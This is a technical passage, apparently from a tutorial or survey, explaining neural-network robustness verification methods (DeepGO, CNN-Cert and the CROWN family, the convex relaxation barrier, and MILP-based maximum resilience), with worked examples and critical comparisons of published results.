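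In the small network, changing each input by at most t changes each weighted sum by at most 2t. The ReLUs do not enlarge these changes. The margin is the difference between the two ReLU outputs, so it changes by at most 4t, and K = 4 is valid. The smallest valid K is 2, because the two neurons cannot both change by 2t at once.

A single evaluation gives a certificate. The margin at (0, 0) is 1, so it is at least 1 − Ke throughout the box of half-width e. With K = 4 this certifies a radius of 1/4, the same as interval bounds give. With K = 2 it certifies 1/2, the exact robustness radius. For a large network nobody knows the smallest valid K, and DeepGO compensates for a loose K by evaluating the network at more points.

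### The saw-tooth bound

Suppose that only one input varies, between a and b. After the network has been evaluated at y, the Lipschitz condition gives

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y|

The right-hand side is a tent with its peak on the graph of w. With several evaluated points, the highest tent at each x forms a saw-tooth curve that never rises above w. Between neighbouring points y and y′, with y < y′, the curve is lowest at

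x = (y + y′)/2 − (w(y′) − w(y))/(2K)

and its height there is

z = (w(y) + w(y′))/2 − K(y′ − y)/2

DeepGO next evaluates the network at the lowest point of the curve. This replaces one tooth with two shallower ones, whose lowest points are both halfway between the old height z and the value just found. The lowest point of the curve is always a lower bound on the minimum of w, and the smallest value found so far is an upper bound. The search stops when these bounds differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε.

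Take the small network with x2 fixed at 0 and x1 between −0.4 and 0.4, where the margin is 1 − 2·ReLU(x1). With K = 4 the search goes as follows:

| x1 evaluated | Margin there | Lower bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.325 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| −0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |

The evaluation at 0.325 does not raise the overall bound because the tooth between −0.4 and 0.1 is still at −0.1. Once the search has refined that tooth too, the bound is positive, which proves safety on this line. The true minimum is 0.2. With K = 2, the bound would have started at −0.2 and reached this minimum after one more evaluation, at x1 = 0.2.

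In one dimension, the search never places a new point within ε/K of an old one, so it needs at most about K(b − a)/ε evaluations.

### Several dimensions

To let x2 vary as well, Ruan and colleagues nest one search inside another. The outer search works on the smallest margin over all x2, which is a function of x1 alone. Each evaluation of this function requires an inner search over x2. At x1 = 0.1, for example, the inner search finds a minimum of 0.5 at x2 = 0.4 and x2 = −0.4, compared with a margin of 0.8 at x2 = 0. Each additional input adds another level of nesting.

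Each inner search stops within a tolerance, which introduces a small error into the search above it. Ruan and colleagues prove that the total error grows only linearly with the number of levels. Because of this error, the computed minimum can be slightly above the true one, and a certificate has to allow for the difference.

The number of evaluations grows much faster, because each level multiplies the total. If every search took five evaluations, as on the line above, two inputs would take 25 and eight would take 390,625. All 784 pixels of an MNIST image would take about 10^548. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that considers all the open searches together and continues the most promising one. This avoids some wasted work but does not remove the exponential growth.

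### DeepGO against Sherlock and Reluplex

The main competing tool in 2018 was Sherlock, which Dutta and colleagues developed to compute output ranges of ReLU networks. To find a maximum, Sherlock climbs from a random input, solving a linear program at each step over the inputs that share the current pattern of active neurons. When the climb stalls, a mixed-integer program checks whether any input in the set beats the best value so far by at least a tolerance δ. If one does, the climb restarts from there; otherwise, the best value plus δ is a proven upper bound.

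The number of neurons limited Sherlock. Dutta and colleagues generated 100 random networks with ten inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and set about half the weights to zero. Given 20 minutes per network, Sherlock solved none of them.

They also trained six networks to imitate known functions of two inputs. Ruan and colleagues trained six of their own on the same data, and compared DeepGO's times with the published times for Sherlock and Reluplex:

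| Hidden layers × neurons | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 × 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 × 500 | 17.8 s | over 1 hour | 6.8 s |
| 1 × 500 | 7.6 s | over 1 hour | 5.3 s |
| 1 × 1000 | 7 min 57.8 s | over 1 hour | 1.8 s |
| 6 × 250 | 9 min 48.4 s | over 1 hour | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was 36 times as fast as Sherlock on average. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the last two networks. On the other four taken together, DeepGO was about twice as fast. They also claim a nearly hundredfold improvement over Reluplex, but this compares Reluplex's average time on the two networks it finished with DeepGO's average on all six. On those two networks alone, DeepGO was about 680 times as fast.

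These factors are only rough comparisons, because the two groups ran different experiments. Dutta and colleagues let both inputs range from −1 to 1 and used a tolerance of 0.001 for Sherlock. Ruan and colleagues used inputs from 0 to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01 for DeepGO. The wider range makes DeepGO's task harder, and the looser tolerance makes it easier. Reluplex does not compute ranges, so Dutta and colleagues had to find them by bisection, querying it repeatedly.

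Ruan and colleagues also say, apparently mistakenly, that the published times came from a 23-core workstation much more powerful than their laptop. Dutta and colleagues used that workstation for the random networks, but they ran these six on a MacBook Pro with three cores and 8 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB in the laptop used for DeepGO.

### Does the cost depend on the size of the network?

Ruan and colleagues claim that DeepGO's performance does not depend on the size of the network. The table offers some support, since the network with 1,000 neurons took less time than either network with 500. The number of evaluations depends on the function's shape and on K, but not directly on the number of neurons.

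But they can still affect the number of evaluations through K. If each of 19 layers contributes a factor of 2 to the product, K is 524,288, and a saw-tooth that steep barely constrains the output between evaluated points. Each evaluation also takes longer in a larger network. So the claim holds for the number of evaluations if a moderate K can be found even as the network grows.

The number of inputs is a much harder limit. All six networks in the table have two inputs. In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks, with between 5 and 19 layers, on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They took 20 images and four patches of eight pixels each, and let the pixels of one patch at a time take any value from black to white. For one image of a zero, the confidence in "zero" was originally 99.95%, and DeepGO computed a range of 74.36% to 99.98%. Confidences add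 up to 100%, so no change to that patch could make the network choose another digit. For another image and a 19-layer network, the range was 1.8% to 100%, and the network misclassified the image that gave the lowest confidence. None of the seven networks was safe for every patch and image.

Eight pixels are only 4% of such an image. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), DeepGO can work with state-of-the-art networks but is "restricted by the number of dimensions to be perturbed". In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for a successor, DeepAgn, whose running time grew exponentially with the number of perturbed pixels. In their audio experiment they varied seven values out of 8,000. DeepGO therefore suits a large network with a handful of uncertain inputs, but it cannot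 feasibly analyse an image classifier when every pixel may change.

### When K is only an estimate

Everything so far assumes that K is valid. DeepGO can also estimate K during the search by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a factor η greater than 1. According to their code page, Ruan and colleagues fixed K in advance for the comparison with Sherlock and Reluplex but estimated it in the MNIST experiments. They describe the image of a zero as "guaranteed to be safe", but that guarantee depends on the estimated K.

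The slope between two sampled points can't exceed the smallest valid Lipschitz constant, but it may be far below it. On the line x2 = 0, the margin falls from 1 to 0.2 over a distance of 0.8, so the slope between the endpoints is 1, while the true constant is 2. Multiplying by η = 1.5 gives a first estimate of K = 1.5, which is too small. The next evaluation happens to give a slope of 2, which raises K to 3. The first K still gave a correct lower bound, but only because the margin on this line never dips below the straight line between its endpoints.

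Along the other axis, x1 = 0 and x2 runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the margin is 1 − |x2|. It equals 0.6 at both endpoints, so the sampled slope is 0 and the update rule, taken literally, gives K = 0. The upper and lower bounds then agree immediately, and the search stops with the range [0.6, 0.6], although the true range is [0.6, 1]. The error is harmless here, but if the margin dipped below zero between two endpoints with equal positive margins, the same calculation would certify an unsafe network as safe.

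Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate does not harm convergence, because the steepest sampled slope approaches the true maximum as the number of evaluations goes to infinity. But every run stops after finitely many evaluations, and the stopping rule uses the same estimated K.

The limit is also doubtful, because it requires the evaluated points to fill the whole interval, and the saw-tooth search saves time by skipping parts of it. In the running example, both teeth to the left of 0.1 have their lowest points at 0.45, above the margin of 0.2 already found at x1 = 0.4, so the search will never return there while K stays at 4. This is correct if K is valid, but if K is too small, the search could permanently miss a steep dip in such a region.

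Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in DeepAgn, where K = 0.1 gave a false safe radius, while values of 1 and above gave the right one but took more iterations. DeepAgn treats the network as a black box, so it cannot use the weights to prove that a value of K is valid. The same difficulty affects DeepNNC, a version for control systems that Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) present in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*. They prove that DeepNNC is sound even if it is stopped at any iteration, but the proof needs valid Lipschitz constants and the tool estimates them from sampled slopes. These methods are sound in the sense used here only when K is proven, and they are then sound at every step.

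### Proven constants and smoother bounds

Someone who has the weights can bound a network's Lipschitz constant more tightly than by multiplying the constants of its layers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes LipSDP, which uses convex optimisation to compute a certified upper bound on the constant of a whole feed-forward network. Tighter bounds generally take more time and memory to compute. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that lightweight methods such as ECLipsE-Fast use much less of both but usually give looser bounds.

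Another option is to build the network so that its constant is known. The test networks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) include 18 whose architecture fixes K at 1 for Euclidean distance. This is less convenient for a box in many dimensions, because the corners are far from the centre. If the box has half-width e around a 784-pixel image, each corner is at a Euclidean distance of 28e, so the bound on the output change is 28e rather than the e that K = 1 might suggest.

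Some recent methods combine a function's slope at a point with a proven limit on how fast the slope changes. Their error shrinks with the square of the distance from that point, so halving a small box cuts the error to a quarter, whereas a saw-tooth's error is only halved. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) applies such bounds within branch and bound over boxes of inputs. Each box takes slightly more work, but the search can discard far more of them. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) goes further by bounding how fast the second derivatives change. These methods need smooth activation functions, so they do not apply directly to ReLU networks, whose slope jumps wherever a neuron switches on.

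## CNN-Cert: fast lower bounds on the robustness radius

If every pixel of an image may change, exact star analysis and DeepGO take far too long on ordinary-sized networks. CNN-Cert avoids this by computing only a certified radius.

A lower bound is often all an engineer needs. If a specification requires a classifier to tolerate changes of 0.03 to every pixel, a certified radius of 0.05 shows that the classifier meets it, and the engineer doesn't need to know that the true radius is 0.1. Computing the exact radius may also be impractical. Boopathy and colleagues could run Reluplex on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, but they report no exact value for a classifier with two such layers. CNN-Cert took 2.3 seconds per image on a convolutional classifier with 8,680 hidden neurons.

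### Two lines for each neuron

CNN-Cert is a form of linear bound propagation, which bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. Its special cases include two earlier methods for fully connected networks, Fast-Lin and CROWN, both from 2018. Fast-Lin comes from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which left convolutional layers to future work. Zhang, Weng and colleagues presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

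All three methods place one line above each activation function and one line below it. The lines only have to be valid between l and u, the bounds on the neuron's weighted sum z. For an unstable ReLU neuron they are

a·z ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any a from 0 to 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation.

The methods differ in how they choose the lower slope a. Fast-Lin sets a = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel and gives the same parallelogram as a zonotope. CROWN minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU by setting a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. CNN-Cert can use either rule.

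### Substituting back to the input

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, the algorithm replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear function of that layer's weighted sums, which are themselves linear in the outputs of the layer before. The algorithm multiplies out the weights, looks at the signs of the new coefficients, and repeats the replacement one layer further back. At the input it has a bound of the form

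m ≥ A·x + B

The lines depend on l and u, so the algorithm must first compute these bounds for every hidden neuron. It does this by treating each earlier layer as the output of a shorter network and substituting back from there. The number of substitution steps therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

In the small network, both neurons have weight −1 in the margin, so only the upper lines matter. With l = −2e and u = 2e they are h1 ≤ z1/2 + e and h2 ≤ z2/2 + e, and

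m ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + e) − (z2/2 + e) = 1 − 2e − x1

It remains to find the worst input. If x may lie anywhere within distance ε of x0 in the Lp norm, the minimum of the linear bound is

A·x0 + B − ε‖A‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For the L-infinity norm, ‖A‖q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Here A = (−1, 0), so the margin is at least 1 − 3e. This gives a certified radius of 1/3, while the true robustness radius is 1/2.

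The same formula works for other norms, including L2, which is Euclidean distance, and L1, which adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates. In the small network, the true radius is 1/2 in all three norms. But the weighted sums vary less over the smaller L2 and L1 balls, so the upper lines lie closer to the ReLU. The bound becomes 1 − (1 + √2)e for L2, which certifies about 0.41, and 1 − 2e for L1, which certifies exactly 1/2.

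In a deeper network, l, u and hence A depend on ε in a complicated way, so the radius at which the bound reaches zero cannot be solved for directly. CNN-Cert finds it by bisection, and the published code uses 15 steps.

The published CNN-Cert method loses precision unnecessarily because it bounds the two class scores separately, then checks whether the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on the rival's. If the two scores were 1 + x1 and x1, these bounds would be 1 − e and e, and the check would fail at e = 1/2 even though the margin is 1 everywhere. Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that subtracting the last layer's weights for the two classes before bounding the difference gives a better result. The calculation for the small network above does this.

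### When the lower line matters

The approximate star also certified 1/3, even though it keeps the whole triangle for each neuron, while CNN-Cert keeps only one of the two lower sides, or a line between them. In this network, increasing h1 or h2 can only reduce the margin, so the minimum lies on the upper sides of the triangles, which both methods use, and the lower slope a has no effect.

Changing the sign of one weight is enough to make it matter. Let the margin be m′ = 1 − h1 + h2, with everything else as before. The true minimum is 1 − 2e, at the corner (e, e), so the robustness radius is still 1/2. Now h2 has a positive weight and needs a lower line:

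m′ ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + e) + a·z2 = 1 − e + (a − 1/2)x1 − (a + 1/2)x2

For any a up to 1/2, the minimum of this bound is 1 − 2e, which certifies the full radius of 1/2. For larger a it is 1 − e − 2ae, and a = 1 certifies only 1/3. CROWN's area-minimising rule sets a = 1 here, because u = |l|, so it certifies a smaller radius than Fast-Lin's parallel lines. The approximate star certifies 1/2 and doesn't require a value for a.

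Both rules are only guesses about which line will help, because they treat each neuron separately and don't account for what the rest of the network does with its output. On real networks, CROWN's is usually better. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 test images, each with one rival class chosen at random. CROWN certified L-infinity radii 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs. CROWN took about twice as long, at 3.6 and 16.7 seconds per image on the two networks.

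### Convolutions instead of large matrices

Fast-Lin and CROWN need a convolutional layer to be rewritten as a matrix, most of whose entries are zero. CNN-Cert keeps the convolutional form throughout. An output of a 3 × 3 convolution depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below, so its linear bounds need coefficients only for that patch. Substituting back through a second layer enlarges the patch to 5 × 5, a third to 7 × 7, and so on. The coefficients differ from position to position because each neuron has its own upper and lower bounding lines, but there are far fewer of them than in a full matrix.

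This advantage shrinks as the patches grow. For images r pixels wide, m layers, k × k filters and n filters per layer, Boopathy and colleagues give the running time as O(r²m⁶k⁴n³), compared with O(r⁶m²n³) for the equivalent fully connected network. Ignoring constants, the second is larger by a factor of (r/(mk))⁴. With 28-pixel-wide images and 3 × 3 filters, this factor is about 30 for four layers but less than 2 for eight.

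The CNN-Cert researchers wrote a version of Fast-Lin that uses sparse matrices to skip zeros. According to the appendix to their paper, CNN-Cert was 25 times as fast as this version on a two-layer network. But on an eight-layer network with 58,240 hidden neurons, CNN-Cert took 422 seconds per image, and the sparse version took only about 60% of that time.

### Other layers and activation functions

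Any layer fits into the method if linear functions can bound its output in terms of its input.

Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each value by constants fixed after training, so it is linear and adds no error. A residual block adds its own input to the output of a pair of convolutional layers. The algorithm substitutes back through the convolutions as usual, then adds 1 to the coefficient of each value that skipped them. This accounts for both paths starting from the same input.

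Max-pooling needs a genuine approximation. For a block of values yi, each between li and ui, the upper bound is

max(yi) ≤ γ + Σ (ui − γ)(yi − li)/(ui − li)

where γ is a constant computed from the li and ui. For two pixels between 0 and 1, γ is 1/2 and the bound is 1/2 + (y1 + y2)/2. It is exact when one pixel is 0 and the other is 1, but too high by 1/2 when they are both 0 or both 1. Boopathy and colleagues derive a linear lower bound in a similar way.

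The sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and arctangent are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. If z is always positive, the lower line joins the two endpoints of the curve and the upper line is a tangent. If z is always negative, the upper line joins the endpoints and the lower line is a tangent. If z can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve somewhere to the right of zero. The algorithm finds this point by bisection, and constructs the lower line the same way from the right endpoint.

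### The experiments of 2018

Boopathy and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection. For most networks they used ten random test images, again with one random rival class for each image. A radius against one rival can be larger than the radius against all of them, so these averages make the networks look somewhat more robust than testing against every rival would. The table gives the L-infinity results for the purely convolutional networks. The attack column shows the average size of the perturbations an attack needed to change the classification to the chosen rival.

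| Data set, layers × filters | Hidden neurons | CNN-Cert radius | Fast-Lin radius | Attack | CNN-Cert time (s) | Fast-Lin time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 × 5 | 8,680 | 0.0491 | 0.0406 | 0.1488 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| MNIST, 4 × 20 | 34,720 | 0.0340 | 0.0291 | 0.1494 | 17.3 | 173.4 |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 10,680 | 0.0305 | 0.0248 | 0.1041 | 5.0 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 5 | 19,100 | 0.0042 | 0.0036 | 0.0229 | 15.1 | 78.0 |
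| CIFAR-10, 5 × 10 | 29,360 | 0.0042 | 0.0037 | 0.0172 | 20.9 | 169.3 |

CNN-Cert certified larger radii than Fast-Lin because it uses CROWN's choice of slope, and it was faster because of its convolutional form. With the same lines, CNN-Cert and CROWN certify the same radii, but CNN-Cert was between 2.5 and 11.4 times as fast. For activation functions other than ReLU, CNN-Cert also used more accurate lines than CROWN, which increased some radii by as much as 260%.

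The paper's largest claimed speedup, 366 times, is over a method that solves the dual of a linear program. On the first network in the table, that method took 853 seconds and certified a radius of 0.0456. This is smaller than CNN-Cert's radius, which is odd because a linear program over the full triangles can't be looser than CNN-Cert's two lines per neuron if both use the same bounds on the hidden neurons. The dual method presumably started from looser bounds. On two small fully connected networks, it certified larger radii than CNN-Cert in the L2 and L1 norms, by up to 18%.

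An even faster method is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. This took about a tenth of a millisecond but certified only 0.0002 on the first network. Boopathy and colleagues call such bounds very loose, and the L-infinity results support this. But on the two-layer MNIST network in their appendix, the Lipschitz product certified a larger radius than CNN-Cert in both the L2 norm (0.257 compared with 0.157) and the L1 norm (0.987 compared with 0.327). On shallow networks it is worth computing both bounds and keeping the larger.

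The gap between certificate and attack is much wider than the gap between rival certificates. In the table, the distances found by the attacks are three to six times CNN-Cert's radii. On the first network the factor is about 18 for L2 and 43 for L1. The true radius could be anywhere in between. On the one network where Reluplex finished, the exact L-infinity radius was 0.083, the attack found 0.087 and CNN-Cert certified 0.037. This suggests that most of the gap comes from CNN-Cert's bound being too low, but the network had only 20 hidden neurons.

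On a seven-layer Tiny ImageNet network, CNN-Cert took an hour and a half per image and certified a radius of 0.0003, while the attack needed a perturbation of 0.477. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is common, that radius is less than a tenth of a grey level. CNN-Cert can process a network of this kind, but the certificate is nearly useless.

Loose bounds also make it risky to compare architectures by their certified radii, which matters because Boopathy and colleagues suggest using CNN-Cert to search for more robust designs. A LeNet-style digit classifier had a certified radius of 0.0120 with pooling layers and 0.0273 without them, but the attack needed larger perturbations on the version with pooling (0.171 compared with 0.124). The smaller certified radius may just reflect the rough linear bound for max-pooling.

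An uncertified estimate is not a safe alternative, because it can exceed the true robustness radius. CLEVER, a method that estimates the radius statistically, gave an average L2 radius of 0.70 for a small residual network on MNIST. The attack changed the classifications with perturbations averaging 0.29, so the true average radius was at most 0.29, less than half CLEVER's estimate. CNN-Cert's lower bound of 0.074 was very conservative but correct.

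### The convex relaxation barrier

The obvious objection to CNN-Cert is that its radii are too small to be useful. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that better bounding lines, or a linear program that uses the whole triangle, can't enlarge them very much.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" covers every method that replaces each activation with a convex region around its graph. The smallest such region for a ReLU is the triangle, so no method of this kind can beat a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron, with the tightest bounds l and u on the neuron's input that such programs can provide. The paper also proves that the dual of the verification problem has the same optimum, so solving the dual instead doesn't help. This limit applies to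 Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert.

In the small network the limit is 1/3, the radius that the approximate star certified.

To see how much the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear program for many networks, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table below gives their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The attack column shows the share of test images that the network misclassifies after an attack with the given radius. The other columns show the share that each method failed to certify. The fast method is an earlier relative of CROWN, and MILP is an exact solver with a one-hour time limit per problem.

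| Training | Radius | Attack | MILP | Full linear program | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To be certifiable | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, about 55% of the images are neither successfully attacked nor certified by the fast method. The full linear program resolves only about 10 of these 55 percentage points and takes vastly more computation. Certified radii show a similar gap. On MNIST networks trained ordinarily or on attacked images, the smallest perturbation found by an attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius, even when the full program computed that radius.

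Training may offer one way around the problem. The network in the last row was trained to make a fast bound as good as possible, and the fast method then comes within four points of the exact answer. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not matter to someone who can choose how to train the network. It remains a problem when a network has to be verified as it is.

### Optimised slopes

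The first improvement brings the bounds closer to the barrier but not past it. Since every slope a between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, a program can search for the best slopes. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this with a technique known as α-CROWN, which uses gradients, as network training does.

For the modified network with margin m′, at e = 0.4 and with a between 1/2 and 1, the lower bound is 0.6 − 0.8a. CROWN's choice, a = 1, gives −0.2, which does not certify the box. The gradient with respect to a is −0.8, so the search reduces a. At a = 1/2 the bound reaches 0.2, which certifies the box. The bound is valid wherever the search stops, even if it has not found the optimum.

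α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes used for the bounds l and u of hidden neurons. But for the original small network no slope makes any difference, and the certified radius stays at 1/3.

### Branch and bound on neurons

A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting unstable neurons, as nnenum does with star sets. In the original small network at e = 0.4, the three cases that sufficed for star sets also suffice with linear bounds.

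Each case covers only part of the box. The active case of neuron 1, for example, covers only inputs with z1 ≥ 0. The closed formula for the worst input ignores such constraints and works on the whole box, so it may return an input outside the case, which makes the bound looser than necessary. Even after every neuron has been split and the network is exactly linear in each case, the bound can remain inconclusive. A linear program can include the constraints, but solving one for each case is slow.

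Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the constraints without a linear program. Suppose the linear bound in the active case of some neuron is 1 + 2x1 + x2, with z1 = x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Over the whole box its minimum is 1 − 3e. Now subtract β·z1 for some β ≥ 0. Since z1 is never negative in this case, the result is still a lower bound:

m ≥ 1 + 2x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 1 + x1. Its minimum over the box is 1 − e, which equals the minimum over the inputs that satisfy the constraint. Each split adds one such β, and the program tunes all of them together with the slopes using gradients.

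The calculation for one case is then a series of matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor can do thousands of cases at once, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN with branch and bound was up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs. This postpones the exponential growth in the number of cases but does not prevent it.

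### Cutting planes

Another way past the barrier is to add inequalities that the triangles miss. A triangle only relates a neuron's output to its weighted sum z, and ignores which inputs produced that sum. In the small network, h1 is the larger of 0 and x1 + x2. Since x1 is at most e and x2 is at least −e, h1 can never exceed x2 + e. In the same way, h2 can never exceed e − x2. Adding the two gives

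h1 + h2 ≤ 2e

The margin is therefore at least 1 − 2e, which certifies the full radius of 1/2 without splitting. Each of these inequalities involves only one neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation for single neurons that overcomes the limit of Salman and colleagues. In its experiments, a fast propagation method with such inequalities outperformed the best possible method based on triangles.

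Cutting planes are extra inequalities that remove impossible points from a relaxation. A wide network has far too many to use them all, so a verifier has to find the few that help.

### From CNN-Cert to α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It first tries linear bounds with optimised slopes and, if they are inconclusive, starts branch and bound with β-CROWN. It adds cutting planes with GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and splits activation functions other than ReLU with GenBaB. For small networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. Ladner and colleagues list these components in their report on the 2026 competition, where α,β-CROWN took first place.

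If the network has few inputs, α,β-CROWN can split the input box instead of the neurons. The linear bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). A newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. The developers say in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it more than halved the problem size and the running time when they verified stability proofs for controllers.

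CNN-Cert itself has not been developed further. Its code was written for Python 3.6 and early versions of TensorFlow, and IBM archived the repository on 22 July 2024. Someone who wants a quick certified radius for a convolutional network today can run α,β-CROWN and stop it before branching starts or after a fixed time. α,β-CROWN's library for linear bounds covers the convolutional, pooling and residual layers that CNN-Cert was built for, as well as recurrent networks and Transformers.

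## Maximum resilience: the exact tolerated perturbation by mixed-integer programming

An engineer choosing sensors for a classifier has to specify how large their errors may be. A robustness check at a fixed radius doesn't help much. If the classifier passes at 0.02, a cheaper sensor with an error of 0.03 might also be good enough, and if it fails at 0.05, the engineer still doesn't know which sensor to buy. A certified radius from CNN-Cert is safe to specify, but it can be less than half the largest safe radius, and the engineer then pays for precision the classifier doesn't need. The specification should give the largest error that is safe for every input the sensors might deliver.

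Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, use mixed-integer programming to compute the exact perturbation a network tolerates. They present this bound as a contract between the network designers and the sensor designers. The network tolerates errors up to the bound, and the sensor designers guarantee that errors stay below it, so neither team needs to know the details of the other's design.

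### What maximum resilience measures

The definition uses the probabilities that a softmax layer assigns to the classes. Softmax exponentiates each class score and divides by the sum of the results. Write p(j, x) for the probability of class j at input x. For a class c and two constants, α ≥ 1 and a whole number k ≥ 1, the maximum perturbation bound Φ is the largest value for which the following holds for all inputs x and all perturbations ε:

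if p(c, x) ≥ α·p(j, x) for every other class j, and |ε1| + … + |εd| < Φ,

then at most k − 1 classes j have p(j, x + ε) ≥ p(c, x + ε)

The smallest Φ of any class is the bound for the whole network.

The bound covers every point of the input domain, including unrealistic images such as pure noise. It does not depend on test images or on assumptions about which inputs are likely.

The definition measures the perturbation in the L1 norm, but data sheets usually give a separate error limit for each sensor. If d sensors can each be wrong by t, their total error can reach d·t, so any per-sensor error below Φ/d is safe, though this limit may be stricter than necessary.

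With k = 1, class c must remain the most probable, while k = 2 allows one other class to become more probable. Cheng and colleagues use k = 2 in their experiments, so their published values only guarantee that the original class stays among the top two. An engineer who needs the predicted class to stay the same needs k = 1.

The constant α excludes inputs that the network classifies with little confidence. Without it, an input on the boundary between two classes would count, and for k = 1 the bound would be zero. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so the condition on α means that the score of c exceeds every other score by at least ln α. These inequalities are linear in the scores.

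Cheng and colleagues' statement that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs with a probability above 0.95 is true for two classes, but not for the ten classes of a digit classifier. With ten classes, the other nine can each have 1/25 of the top class's probability, so the top class is only guaranteed a probability of 25/34, or about 74%. Guaranteeing 95% would require an α of 171.

In the small network, the scores are 1 and h1 + h2, so an input qualifies if its margin is at least ln α. One unit of L1 perturbation can lower the margin by at most 2, which happens along the x1 axis when both neurons are active. One smallest harmful perturbation therefore goes from ((1 − ln α)/2, 0), where the margin is ln α, to (1/2, 0), where it is 0. Its size, (ln α)/2, is the maximum resilience of the correct class. This is 0 for α = 1, about 0.35 for α = 2 and 1/2 for α = e. For larger α no input qualifies,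 because the margin never exceeds 1.

The robustness radius, by contrast, is defined for a single input. In the L1 norm, it is 1/2 at (0, 0), 0.1 at (0.4, 0), and 1.5 at (−1, 0). For k = 1, maximum resilience is the smallest robustness radius among all inputs that meet the condition on α.

A running system receives only the disturbed input, while the condition on α concerns the undisturbed one. With k = 1, the system can check the condition on the disturbed input instead, because distance is the same in both directions. If a sensor reading meets the condition and the true values lie within Φ of it, the network assigns the same class to both.

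### One binary variable for each ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent a ReLU exactly by means of a variable b that must be 0 or 1. With proven bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the weighted sum of an unstable neuron, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. Since h cannot be negative, this case requires z ≥ 0. If b = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality follows from the bounds on z. So for every z between l and u, the only possible output is h = ReLU(z). At z = 0 both values of b are allowed, and both give h = 0.

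*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence and extends it to whole networks by applying it to each neuron and adding the equations of the affine layers. The proof needs valid bounds. If someone mistakenly set u = 0.4 for both neurons of the small network, h1 + h2 could never exceed 0.8, and the program would report that no counterexample exists anywhere.

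Cheng and colleagues use the big-M method, named after the single large constant M that replaces u and −l. To compute maximum resilience, they include the network twice, once for x and once for x + ε, and minimise the size of ε. Every perturbation smaller than the smallest harmful one is harmless, so this minimum gives the maximum tolerated error.

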